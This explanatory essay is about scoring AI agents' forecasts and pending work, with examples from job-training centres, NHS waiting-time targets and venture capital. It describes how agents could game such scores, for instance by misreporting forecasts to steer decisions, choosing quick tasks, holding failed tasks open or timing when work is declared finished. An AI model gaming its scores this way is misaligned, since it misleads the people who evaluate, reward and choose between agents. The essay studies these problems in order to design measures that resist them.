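The probabilities cancel, so the agent can't improve its score by steering the choice. The censoring weights for pending tasks use the same idea, giving a large weight to a task that had a small chance of being observed.

Suppose the client now picks the option with the higher report 95% of the time and the other one 5% of the time.

| Scoring | Honest report | Option one reported as 5% |
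|---|---|---|
| Client always picks the higher report, ordinary Brier score | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Client picks it 95% of the time, score divided by the probability | 0.33 | 0.63 |

*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) compares this to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question per exam. If students know that some questions are more likely to be graded, they will neglect the others. The assistant can prevent this by giving every question some chance of being graded and dividing the grade by that chance, so that the expected grade is the same as if the assistant had graded the whole exam.

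They also proved that a market needs the randomness. If an option has no chance of being chosen, the forecast for it can never be checked against an outcome, so the forecaster has no reason to get it right.

In 5% of cases, the client takes an option with a 10% chance of success instead of one with a 60% chance, which lowers its overall success rate from 60% to 57.5%. This loss is small compared with the loss from following a dishonest agent, but it would be larger if the worse option could do serious damage.

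The scores also become much noisier. An option that the client picks 5% of the time gets a weight of 1/0.05 = 20. With an honest forecast of 10% for option two, the weighted score from this option would be:

| What happens | Probability | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|
| Client picks option one | 95% | 0 |
| Client picks option two, which fails | 4.5% | 20 × 0.01 = 0.2 |
| Client picks option two, which succeeds | 0.5% | 20 × 0.81 = 16.2 |

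The average is still 0.09, but nearly all of it comes from an event that happens once in 200 decisions. The standard deviation is 1.14, compared with 0.24 if the client could observe option two every time, so the client would need about 23 times as many decisions to estimate the agent's accuracy on option two equally well. An agent with a few dozen decisions on record could easily get a good or bad score by luck.

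If the company pays for accuracy, the weights also multiply the payments. Chen and colleagues show that the possible loss grows without limit as an option's probability approaches zero. To stay within a budget, the company has to give each option a probability of at least the largest unweighted payment divided by the budget. With a largest payment of €100 and a budget of €2,000, that minimum is 5%.

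Experts also know that a manager who has just learned that one developer is slower has good reason to ignore the random draw if it picks that developer. Chen and colleagues call following the draw in such a case "simply not credible" and think a more believable method is needed before anyone uses these markets in practice. However, the manager doesn't have to announce the exact probabilities in advance. According to *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021), forecasters only need to trust that every option has some chance of being chosen.

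Random choice is easier to justify when an agent makes many small, reversible recommendations, such as which of two test suites to run first. For each decision, the company has to record the probability of every option as well as the choice, because it needs those probabilities to calculate the weights later.

There is one exception, in which the company can always follow the forecasts. *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021) studies forecasters who report at the same time, without seeing each other's reports. None of them knows which option the combined reports will favour, so as far as each forecaster knows, any option might be tested. Under certain technical conditions, this uncertainty makes the random draw unnecessary. A company with several agents could use this approach by asking them separately, but agents built on the same language model may be able to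 predict each other's answers.

### Rewarding good decisions instead

A company that only wants to know which option to take can ask the agent for a recommendation and score it by how well the recommended option turns out. The 2014 paper by Chen and colleagues shows that this can work with a single expert and without choosing options at random. In the example, the agent would expect 0.6 successes from recommending option one and 0.1 from option two, so it would recommend option one.

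The drawback is that the accuracy of the probabilities no longer matters. An agent that reports 99% and 98% does as well as one that reports 60% and 10%, since the client picks the first option either way. Boeken and colleagues partly fix this by adding a small reward for accuracy. The reward must be smaller than the difference in expected results between any two options, so that the agent can't gain by recommending a worse one.

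In the example the difference is 0.5, so the company might add 0.4 × (1 − Brier score) to the reward. An honest agent then expects a reward of 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.76 = 0.90, while one that steers the client to option two expects 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.91 = 0.46. Overstating option one's chance also lowers the expected reward. But the company has to know roughly how far apart the options are, and the agent still has no reason to be accurate about option two as long as the chance it states for option two stays below the one it states for option one.

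Boeken and colleagues also suggest removing the advantage of predictable options from the score. If the agent gave the same forecast p in n cases with the same option, and a share f of them succeeded, the score is

(f − p)² − f(1 − f)/(n − 1).

The second term corrects for chance, so an accurate forecast scores zero on average whether the option is easy or hard to predict. In the example, an agent no longer gains by lying about option one to get option two chosen, but it doesn't lose anything either, because option one remains untested. The method also needs at least two comparable cases for each option, and many company decisions happen only once.

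### Hedging with rare conditions

An agent often chooses the conditions attached to its claims, so it can affect which claims get tested even if nobody follows its advice. For example, the claim "If you migrate the database, retrain the staff and keep your current provider, costs will fall by a fifth" can be tested only if all three conditions are met. If each condition has an independent 50% chance of being met, the company will be able to test about one such claim in eight.

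Excluding claims whose condition does not occur distorts an agent's track record most when the agent attaches rare conditions to its weakest claims. Suppose an agent makes 50 claims that would prove right 90% of the time, with conditions that occur half the time, and another 50 that would prove right 30% of the time, with conditions that occur 2% of the time. On average, 25 of the strong claims and one of the weak ones can be tested, and 22.8 of those 26 prove right. The agent's measured accuracy is therefore 88%, but it would have been 60% if every condition had occurred.

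Conditions can also be useful. If the savings depend on keeping the current provider, the agent should say so. A rule against conditions would encourage it to leave out assumptions the company needs to know.

The simplest remedy is to report the share of claims tested next to the score. A score of 88% with only 26 of 100 claims tested is a much weaker recommendation than 88% alone. Reporting the tested share for each type of claim would also help, since 25 of the 50 strong claims were tested but only one of the 50 weak ones.

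The company can also require the agent to give a probability for the condition, which shows readers how much the claim matters. An agent that believes the probability is 2% but reports 50% to make the claim look more relevant worsens its expected Brier score on the condition from 0.02 to 0.25. The company should keep these scores separate from those for the claims themselves. Otherwise an agent could improve its average by adding conditions that almost certainly won't occur, since it gets nearly perfect scores for predicting that they won't.

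### Forecasting all four combinations

A more complete version asks the agent for the probability of every combination of A and B:

| | Costs fall by a fifth | They don't |
|---|---|---|
| Company migrates | 16% | 4% |
| Company doesn't migrate | 8% | 72% |

These numbers imply a 20% chance of a migration. The chance of the savings is 16/20 = 80% with a migration and 8/80 = 10% without one. Exactly one of the four combinations will happen, so the company can score the forecast whether or not it migrates.

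Asking for the combinations also prevents some contradictions. Suppose an agent, asked separately, gives a 50% chance that the company migrates, an 80% chance of the savings if it does, and a 30% chance of both. The last number should be 40% (80% of 50%). According to *Dominating countably many forecasts* (2014), de Finetti called a set of conditional forecasts coherent if no rival set has a lower total Brier penalty in every possible case. These three are not coherent, because answers of 46.5%, 75% and 34.9% would get a slightly lower total penalty whether the company migrates and saves, migrates without saving, or doesn't migrate.

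In the version of ForecastBench that Karger and colleagues presented in April 2025, half of the 1,000 questions in each set for language models were four-way questions. Each combined two ordinary questions from the same source, and the models had to give a probability for each of the four possible pairs of outcomes.

However, scoring all four combinations doesn't make an untested claim testable. If the company doesn't migrate and costs don't fall, the squared errors in the table add up to

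0.16² + 0.04² + 0.08² + (1 − 0.72)² = 0.112.

If the company doesn't migrate, an agent that swapped the 16% and the 4% would get the same score, even though it thinks a migration has only a 20% chance of bringing the savings. The swapped forecast scores worse on average, so the score still rewards honesty if the agent can't affect the decision. But the average difference is only 0.029, and it would be a hundredth of that if the chance of a migration were 2% instead of 20%.

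Good scores on questions that combine two events, A and B, don't necessarily show that a forecaster understands how A affects B. The human forecasters on ForecastBench didn't answer the combination questions. Karger and colleagues calculated the humans' forecasts on these by treating the two events as independent, which put the humans at a disadvantage. On a set of single and combination questions, the superforecasters' median forecast still scored better than the best language model, with a Brier score of 0.076 compared with 0.130. The scores probably depended mostly on accuracy about the single events.

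### Evidence from similar cases

Even if the company doesn't migrate, the agent may have given the same forecast to other companies that did. Suppose it told 100 clients that migrating had a 68% chance of cutting their costs by a fifth. Fifty of them migrated and 34 of those (68%) got the savings, so the forecast looks exactly right.

An estimate that is right for the clients that migrated may still be badly wrong for those that didn't. Suppose 50 of 100 clients have old databases, where a migration brings the savings 80% of the time, and 50 have new ones, where it does so 20% of the time. If 40 clients with old databases and 10 with new ones migrate, we would expect 32 + 2 = 34 of those 50 to get the savings, or 68%. If the other 50 had migrated, we would expect only 8 + 8 = 16 of them to get the savings, or 32%.

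| Database | Clients | Migrated | Savings after migrating | Didn't migrate | Would have saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 50 | 40 | 32 | 10 | 8 |
| New | 50 | 10 | 2 | 40 | 8 |
| All | 100 | 50 | 34 (68%) | 50 | 16 (32%) |

If the record includes the age of each database, the company can compare clients of the same kind and get the right answer for both kinds. This works only if some clients of each kind have migrated, and it can't correct for unrecorded differences, such as how skilled each client's engineers were.

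The same problem affects how a conditional forecast can be interpreted. Metaculus forecasters thought a decline in Alphabet's value was more likely if Bing gained market share, but that doesn't show how much of the decline Bing would cause, because bad decisions at Google could lead to both. A forecast can also be accurate for companies that choose to migrate and still poorly predict what would happen if another company did. Boeken and colleagues therefore assume that, when an agent's forecasts guide a decision, nothing else influences both the decision and the outcome.

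Choosing at random makes this assumption much safer. If a draw decides which clients migrate, an old database is as likely as a new one to end up in the tested group, and a skilled engineer is as likely as an unskilled one. The draws that keep an agent honest therefore also provide the best evidence about the option each client didn't take. If each decision has a 5% chance of being tested, though, it takes 400 decisions to get about 20 tests.

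Even a perfect experiment gives only a rate for a group of clients. If 20% of clients with new databases get the savings, one agent could reasonably forecast 20% for a particular client, while a second agent may have good grounds for forecasting 60% because of something unusual about that client. If the client doesn't migrate, nobody can find out which agent was right. The company can only check whether the second agent's higher forecasts were more accurate for clients that did migrate.

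## How scoring rules for pending work change what agents choose

An agent can raise its score with a false forecast if the forecast determines which option a client tries. It can also do so without stating anything false, by taking quick tasks instead of slow ones or by leaving failed tasks open.

### When a score becomes an incentive

A scoring rule changes what an agent does only if the score affects the agent and the agent influences what goes into the score.

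If a developer uses a score as a reward, training makes the behavior that raised the score more common. A company may also try several versions of an agent and keep the one with the best record, or use the records to decide which agent gets next month's work. Paleka and colleagues expect this kind of selection among forecasting systems, since people are likely to keep using the ones that perform best.

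An agent influences its score if it chooses its tasks, words its own claims or decides when a task closes. A coding agent that picks its own issues and withdraws its own pull requests has much more influence than one that works through a fixed queue and waits for maintainers to close its pull requests.

A scoring rule that favors quick tasks can lead to agents that choose more of them, even if no agent intends to raise its score. Suppose a company tests ten versions of an agent that are equally good but differ in how often they pick quick tasks. If quick tasks score better, the company will probably keep a version that picks many of them and base the next ten on it. Paleka and colleagues make a similar point about forecasting tests, where a system can end up exploiting a flaw because its developers were trying to improve the result.

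### A quick task or a slow one

Suppose an agent can choose one of two tasks that need the same amount of its working time. The quick one is worth 1 to the company, succeeds 80% of the time and always resolves before the next review. The slow one is worth 5 and succeeds 70% of the time, but it has only a 10% chance of resolving before the review, whether it will succeed or fail.

The quick task has an expected value of 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 and the slow one has 0.7 × 5 = 3.5, so the company should prefer the slow one. But the expected number of successes confirmed by the review is 0.8 for the quick task and 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 for the slow one. An agent rewarded for confirmed successes will do best by never taking a slow task.

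The table shows what an agent would score on average if it took only one kind of task.

| Scoring rule | Only quick tasks | Only slow tasks | What raises the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop pending tasks | 80% | 70% | tasks whose early results are good |
| Count pending tasks as failures | 80% | 7% | speed |
| Fixed window that ends at the review | 80% | 7% | speed, up to the end of the window |
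| Provisional score from an accurate stand-in | 80% | 70% | tasks that are likely to succeed |
| Wait until every task has matured | 80% | none yet, 70% later | tasks that are likely to succeed |
| Add up the value confirmed by the review | 0.8 | 0.35 | value that shows quickly |
| Add up the value once every task has matured | 0.8 | 3.5 | value |

Only the last rule favours the slow task. A success rate doesn't measure what a success is worth, even if the company waits for all the outcomes. If the company adds up value but counts only what it can confirm at the review, the slow task comes out ahead only if more than 0.8/3.5, or about 23%, of slow tasks resolve in time.

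To solve the problem, the company has to add up the value each agent produces in a given amount of time. Weighting valuable tasks more heavily within a success rate isn't enough, because an agent with only slow tasks would still achieve 70% of the value available to it, compared with 80% for an agent with only quick ones.

Dropping pending tasks makes slow work almost irrelevant to the score, although the rule looks fairly harmless in the table. An agent with 50 tasks of each kind would have an expected 43.5 successes among 55 resolved tasks, or 79%. If it then failed at every slow task, its score at the review would fall only to 73%, while its true success rate would fall from 75% to 40%.

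The bias in the resolved-only score can also favour slow tasks. If nine of the first ten slow tasks to resolve succeeded, slow tasks would score 90% and the agent would get a higher score by taking them.

The provisional score is only as accurate as the estimates it uses for pending outcomes. If the company uses the agent's own forecasts and the agent claims to be certain that every pending task will succeed, slow tasks score 0.07 + 0.9 = 97%.

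### Holding failures open

An agent that can't choose its tasks may still decide when they close. Suppose 60 of its 100 tasks have succeeded and 40 have failed, but it leaves 20 of the failures open. If only resolved tasks count, its score rises from 60/100 = 60% to 60/80 = 75%. If the agent left all 40 failures open, it would score 100%.

The share of all started tasks that succeeded within a fixed window stays at 60%, because open failures are still in the denominator. Counting pending tasks as failures also gives 60%. But leaving failures open can inflate a provisional score. If each open task is credited with the agent's usual 60% success rate, the 20 hidden failures count as 12 successes and the score is 72%.

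An agent can keep a task open without looking suspicious, for example by asking for one more review or pushing a small commit every few days so that a pull request never looks abandoned. Devin instead closes its inactive pull requests, which lowers its resolved-only score. Training it on that score would teach it to stop closing them.

The wording of a claim can have the same effect. "Your hosting costs will fall by a fifth at some point" has no deadline, so it can never be proved false. An agent that makes only such claims will have a resolved-only score of 100% as soon as one of them comes true.

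An agent can also raise its score by choosing when to declare its work finished. Suppose it has repaired a service that still works on only half of all days, at random. If the company checks on a fixed day, the repair has a 50% chance of counting as a success. If the agent can wait up to three days and declare the job finished on the first good one, that chance rises to 1 − 0.5³ = 87.5%, although the repair is no better.

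### Job-training centres that chose the day

American job-training centres had this last kind of freedom. The Job Training Partnership Act of 1982 gave more than 620 local centres wide discretion over whom to train and how, and centres that did well on a few measures received modest budget increases. The most important measure in the programme's first decade was the share of trainees who had a job on the day the centre closed their case.

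Courty and Marschke (2003), in *Making Government Accountable*, describe how centres used that date and how the Department of Labor responded. Under the programme's predecessor, centres could keep a case open as long as they liked. The department found that some trainees were still listed as enrolled two or three years after their last contact with the programme, which kept these unsuccessful cases out of the results.

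No money yet depended on these measures. Heckman, Heinrich and Smith argue that even small cash awards can be strong incentives in such programmes, because they bring reputation and recognition. A place on a public leaderboard could plausibly matter to an AI developer for the same reason.

The new programme required centres to close a case after 90 days without training. This ended the longest delays, but centres could still choose which day to close a case within the 90 days. On average, they closed it immediately if the trainee had a job when training ended. If the trainee found a job within the next 90 days, the centre closed the case as soon as the job began. Otherwise, it waited until the last day. The employment rate would have been about 20% lower on average if centres had reported it on the day training ended.

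Some of this delay may have been innocent, since finding a job takes time and a centre can help, but the pattern at the end of the financial year is harder to explain that way. Each year's score started from zero, so a centre could choose which year an unemployed trainee would count in. Centres comfortably above their target, or hopelessly below it, tended to close these cases before the year ended, while those only just above it tended to delay closing them.

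Martínez-Moyano and Marschke, in *Dynamics of Performance Measurement Systems in JTPA*, wrote this behaviour as a rule for a computer simulation. Suppose the target is 64% and a centre has closed 200 cases, 140 of them with a job. It also has 40 unemployed trainees waiting. Closing all 40 cases would reduce the rate from 70% to 58%. Under the rule, the centre therefore closes only as many as the target allows,

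140/0.64 − 200 = 18.75,

which means 18 whole cases, and carries the other 22 into the next year.

Courty and Marschke (2004), in *An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives*, concluded that timing closures harmed the programme's true goal and didn't just change how results were recorded. The centres that timed their closures most had the smallest earnings gains per trainee. Courty and Marschke suggest that watching the caseload took staff time away from training. But a badly managed centre might also train people poorly and watch its dates closely, so the evidence of harm is weaker than the evidence that centres chose their dates.

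In 1990 the department began to phase in measures of employment and earnings over the three months after a case closed. Courty and Marschke surveyed staff by telephone, and nine of the eleven administrators who answered this part said case managers had begun to monitor trainees until the three months were over. Some centres offered childcare, transport and clothing allowances, and case managers pressed employers to keep trainees until the third month. All the administrators said they did not contact trainees after that. The survey was small and relied on memory, but it suggests that the new measures shifted some of the centres' attention to the three months after a case closed, but not to the longer term.

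Centres could also choose whom to train, much as an agent might choose quick tasks. Researchers call it *cream-skimming* when a provider picks the people most likely to succeed. Koning and Heinrich (2013) found evidence of it in employment programmes that moved from partial to full payment by results, but little effect on outcomes. Full payment by results seemed to increase job placements among the more employable clients without making their jobs last longer. *The Performance of Performance Standards*, by Heckman, Heinrich and Smith, also found that the efficiency gains or losses from cream-skimming in the American programme were small.

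Choosing easy cases is not always harmful. It does a lot of harm in the quick-or-slow example because the neglected task is worth more than four times as much.

### A hospital target that penalised treating long waiters

England's National Health Service promises patients that non-urgent treatment will start within 18 weeks of referral. NHS England (2015) lists the three standards it had been using to measure this. Two covered patients who had started treatment, and required 90% of those admitted to hospital and 95% of the others to have waited no more than 18 weeks. The third required 92% of patients still waiting to have waited less than 18 weeks so far.

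The first two standards are like a resolved-only score, because a patient enters the calculation only when treatment starts. Suppose a hospital admits 1,000 patients in a month, of whom 900 have waited less than 18 weeks, so it just meets the 90% standard. If it admits one more patient who has waited longer, its score falls to 900/1,001 = 89.9% and it misses the standard, whereas leaving that patient on the list would keep the score at 90%.

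*Making waiting time standards work for patients* (Keogh, 2015), a letter from the service's medical director, described this as a "black mark" for treating people who had already waited too long. Hospitals apparently responded to it. According to a House of Lords speech (Parallel Parliament, 2015), they managed their lists on the basis that they could treat only one patient with a long wait for every nine with short waits.

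The government suspended the targets for most of the period from June 2014 to March 2015. The King's Fund's *NHS waiting times* reports that, among patients who had waited more than 26 weeks, hospitals treated 25% more as admissions and 50% more without admission between June 2014 and May 2015 than in the same period a year earlier. This fits the idea that the targets had kept these patients waiting. But by suspending the targets, the government also signalled that it wanted these patients treated, so the targets may not explain the whole increase.

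In June 2015 NHS England accepted Keogh's advice to abolish the two standards for completed treatments and keep the one for people still waiting. It's harder for a hospital to improve its score on the retained standard by leaving someone untreated. Keogh credits that standard with reducing the number of people waiting more than 18 weeks by almost 100,000 in the year after its announcement.

The remaining standard has had problems too. Hospitals made less effort once they had reached the 92%, according to a long-term analysis described by Medical Xpress (2023). A waiting list can also get shorter without anyone receiving treatment, if staff remove obsolete entries. According to a comment piece on HSJ's *All Targets articles* page, such "validation exercises" kept the recovery of waiting lists on track one May. Removing obsolete entries is reasonable, but it makes a score based on open cases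 depend on who decides what is obsolete.

A better measure also cannot provide the capacity to treat people. In May 2026 the 18-week figure was 65.3%. Healthwatch welcomed this in *NHS waiting times for non-urgent care* (2026) because it met an interim target of 65%.

### Venture capital firms that sold early

Most of a young venture capital firm's record is pending, because the firm buys stakes in new companies and may wait years to learn what they are worth. An initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public, is one way to turn a pending investment into a visible success.

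Gompers (1996), in *Grandstanding in the venture capital industry*, proposed that young venture capital firms take companies public early to build a reputation and raise money for their next fund. In a sample of 433 IPOs, companies backed by young firms were younger than those backed by established ones. Their shares were also more underpriced, meaning they were sold further below the price they reached once trading began. The young firms had spent less time on the companies' boards and held smaller stakes. They also timed the IPOs to come before or during fundraising for their next fund.

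A firm that sells early makes the quick-or-slow choice with real money, accepting a lower price now to have a success that investors can see. Pinheiro (2008), in *Venture Capital and Underpricing*, explains early sales differently, arguing that a firm can look after only a few companies at once and has to sell some to take up new opportunities. The timing around fundraising seems to favour Gompers's explanation, though a firm raising a new fund will also soon need time for new investments.

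Early completions can also be ambiguous. An agent that hands in work sooner when its queue is full may be making room for other tasks rather than trying to look good before a review. The company could check whether completions bunch before reviews even when the queue is short.

### Forecasters who want their scores soon

If a forecast can come true early but can prove false only at its deadline, a forecaster who cares more about this year's score than about later ones has a reason to overstate the probability. Lehmann attributes this argument to forthcoming work with Hoga. Overstating the probability improves the score as soon as the event happens, but lowers it only at the deadline if the event doesn't happen.

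A small calculation gives an idea of the size. Let q be the true probability of a yes, and suppose a score that arrives with an early yes matters w times as much to the forecaster as one that arrives at the deadline. The forecaster then minimises

qw(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²,

which is lowest at p = qw/(qw + 1 − q). If both scores matter equally, w is 1 and the best answer is the honest one, p = q. If the early score matters twice as much and the true probability is 10%, the best answer is 0.2/1.1, or 18%. For a claim that something will last, where only a no can come early, the same forecaster would shade the probability downwards.

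An AI agent can be in this position without being at all impatient. If a developer chooses between versions of the agent before any deadline has passed, the scores that arrive at the deadline don't influence the choice. In the formula, w is then infinite, and a forecast of 100% does best.

Filtering the data afterwards doesn't undo shading, so the company has to prevent it. For example, it can release the scores for yes and no at the same time, or ask for a separate probability for each period.

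### Do AI agents respond in the same way?

The evidence about trainers, hospitals and investors comes from people who understood the rules and had time to learn how to use them. Studies of AI agents' work show that agents differ in how fast their tasks close and in who closes them. But Nachuma and Zibran, Russo, and Alam and colleagues studied existing pull requests. They didn't test whether changing the scoring rule would make agents choose other tasks or leave more failures open, so their results can't show that a rule caused any behaviour.

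Paleka and colleagues leave the question open for a related kind of gaming. When many forecasts depend on one uncertain event, such as an election, a forecaster can improve its chance of coming first by treating one result as certain. Suppose 20 forecasts all depend on an election that either side is equally likely to win. Answering 50% each time gives a Brier score of 0.25. Treating one side's win as certain gives a score of 0 or 1 with equal probability, which is worse on average (0.5) but beats the honest forecaster half the time.

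An early review makes such bets more attractive, because few independent outcomes are known by then. People do this deliberately. Paleka and colleagues cite the winner of a 2022 forecasting contest, who had structured his answers to maximise his chance of winning. They consider it unclear whether current language models do the same, partly because the models aren't consistent enough to make the same bet across many questions.

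A developer could test the effect of the scoring rule directly with a simple experiment. It could train copies of one agent on the same mix of quick and slow tasks, rewarding half the copies by the resolved-only score and half by value at maturity, then compare which tasks each group chose and how long each kept failures open.

A company that cannot do this can look for indirect signs. In *A General Test of Gaming*, Courty and Marschke measure how closely a score tracks the true goal before and after people start to reward it. If the correlation falls, gaming is a likely reason. Their data from a public organisation fitted this pattern. A company could similarly compare an agent's 30-day results with its one-year results. Suppose 90% of the tasks recorded as successes after 30 days still looked good after a year, but only 60% did once the company began to choose agents by their 30-day score.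 Gaming could explain this fall, but so could harder tasks, so the company should compare tasks of the same kind.

### Having someone else choose tasks and dates

The simplest way to stop an agent from filling its record with quick tasks is to have someone else assign its work. If a manager gives every agent 50 quick and 50 slow tasks, no agent can improve its score by choosing which tasks to take. But each agent still decides how much effort to put into each task. An extra success on a slow task is only a tenth as likely to be confirmed by the review as one on a quick task, so a rule based on confirmed successes still draws effort away from slow work.

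The manager may also know less than the agent about what the agent does well, and may want an agent they recommended to look good. If the agent has to choose its own tasks, the company can compare its results with the normal success rate for each kind of task. Suppose quick tasks normally succeed 85% of the time and slow ones 60%. The agent in the example is then 5 points below normal on quick tasks and 10 points above on slow ones, so it scores better by choosing slow work.

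The Department of Labor similarly adjusted its targets for local labour markets and the characteristics of each centre's trainees. Such adjustments can cover only recorded differences, so an agent that can recognise the easiest tasks within a category will still gain by choosing them.

Fixing the closing date in advance prevents an agent from holding failures open. The date has to be a single day, because a deadline, such as the end of the 90-day window, lets the agent pick the best day before it. With a fixed day, the unreliable repair counts as a success 50% of the time, as it should.

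The follow-up measure for trainees shows that when the measurement date is fixed, effort can stop as soon as it has passed. Measuring over a longer period helps. For example, the company can record the share of days on which the service worked during the following three months. Courty and Marschke point out that a longer period also makes its starting day matter less. Alternatively, the company can pick a date at random and not tell the agent, but it will then learn about some tasks later than it would like. Both methods require more checking than a single inspection on a known day.

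### Scoring tasks by when they started

A company can also group tasks by the month they started and report how each group stands after 30 days, 90 days and a year. This fixes the denominator before anyone knows the outcomes. Leaving a failure open or carrying it into the next financial year doesn't remove it from the denominator. The training centres could move failures between years because their score grouped trainees by the year their cases closed.

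An agent may influence when a task counts as started. If it can explore tasks before accepting them, it can accept only the ones that are going well. The start date should therefore be the day someone offers the task to the agent, and the record should include the tasks it declines.

Scoring at a single age also gives the agent no reason to finish a task that has missed the window. This is a milder form of the problem with long waiters, since finishing late doesn't make the score worse. Scoring at several ages helps, because a task that misses the 90-day window can still count in the one-year score.

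A pass mark adds another distortion. *Effect of cancer waiting time standards in the English National Health Service* found strong evidence of threshold effects around a standard under which 85% of patients should start treatment within 62 days of referral. The paper suggests that the effect was clearest for this standard because it carried higher penalties than the two-week one, left more room for improvement above the pass mark, and gave hospitals several points at which to intervene before treatment. A company can instead reward every improvement in the rate equally, if it can afford to pay for each one.

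### Holding back credit until tasks mature

If the company gives no credit until the outcome is known, the agent can't gain from optimistic provisional scores, but quick tasks will still earn credit first. To remove that advantage, the company has to hold back credit for every task until it reaches the same age. With a one-year wait, quick and slow tasks from January both count the following January, even if the quick ones succeeded within a day.

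The drawback is a year without feedback. Courty and Marschke describe the same trade-off between timely and accurate measures. An experiment to measure what the job-training programme really achieved covered only 16 centres, took seven years and, by one estimate, cost more than $21 million.

Late credit may also come too late to influence the agent. Suppose the company adds up confirmed value for as long as it uses a version, and an open slow task has a one in ten chance of resolving by each new review. If the company keeps the version after each review with probability k, the expected credit for a slow task is

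0.35 + 0.35 × 0.9k + 0.35 × (0.9k)² + … = 0.35/(1 − 0.9k).

This is more than the 0.8 for a quick task only if k is above 62.5%. If a company replaces its agent at half of its reviews on average, k is 50%, so quick tasks earn more credit even though slow ones are worth more. The company can prevent this by continuing to credit a retired version's tasks, but only if someone still uses those results to train or choose its successors.

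Rewarding early milestones while the final outcome is pending can shift effort from the outcome to the milestone. In April 1999 the British government set a two-week deadline for women with suspected breast cancer to see a specialist. *Effect of the UK government's 2-week target on waiting times in women* found that in southeast England this first wait became shorter but the wait for treatment became longer, so the total wait hardly changed. *The Performance of Performance Standards* found that short-term measures in the job-training programme it studied were only weakly related to long-term effects, and sometimes negatively.

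Some stand-ins do reflect expected long-term results. Courty and Marschke give the example of a chief executive whose decisions will produce results only after several years. The owners of a listed company can judge these decisions by the share price, because it reflects expected future profits. Job training has no such price, and neither do most of the tasks that companies give to agents. For those tasks, the company can use provisional scores to spot problems early, but should not use them to set rewards or choose between agents.

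### Weighting tasks by value

Holding back credit makes the comparison fair, but the agent in the example would still prefer quick tasks under any rule that counts successes equally. Adding up the value of successes instead corrects this only if the assigned values are roughly right. If a slow task assigned a value of 5 were actually worth 1.1, its expected value would be 0.77 and the quick task would be the better choice.

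The agent shouldn't set the values itself, because it could improve its score by exaggerating them. Someone else should record them when the task starts. Otherwise people may decide afterwards that the successes were important and the failures were not.

A score based on value is also noisier. Suppose an agent has 90 tasks worth 1 each and ten worth 50 each. The ten large tasks make up 500 of the 590 total, or 85%. If all the tasks are equally likely to succeed, the share of value the agent achieves varies about as much as a success rate based on 14 equally valuable tasks (590²/(90 × 1² + 10 × 50²) ≈ 14). One unlucky failure on a large task lowers this share by more than eight percentage points. The company can also report the ordinary success rate, but if it chooses agents by that rate, they again have a reason to avoid the slow tasks.
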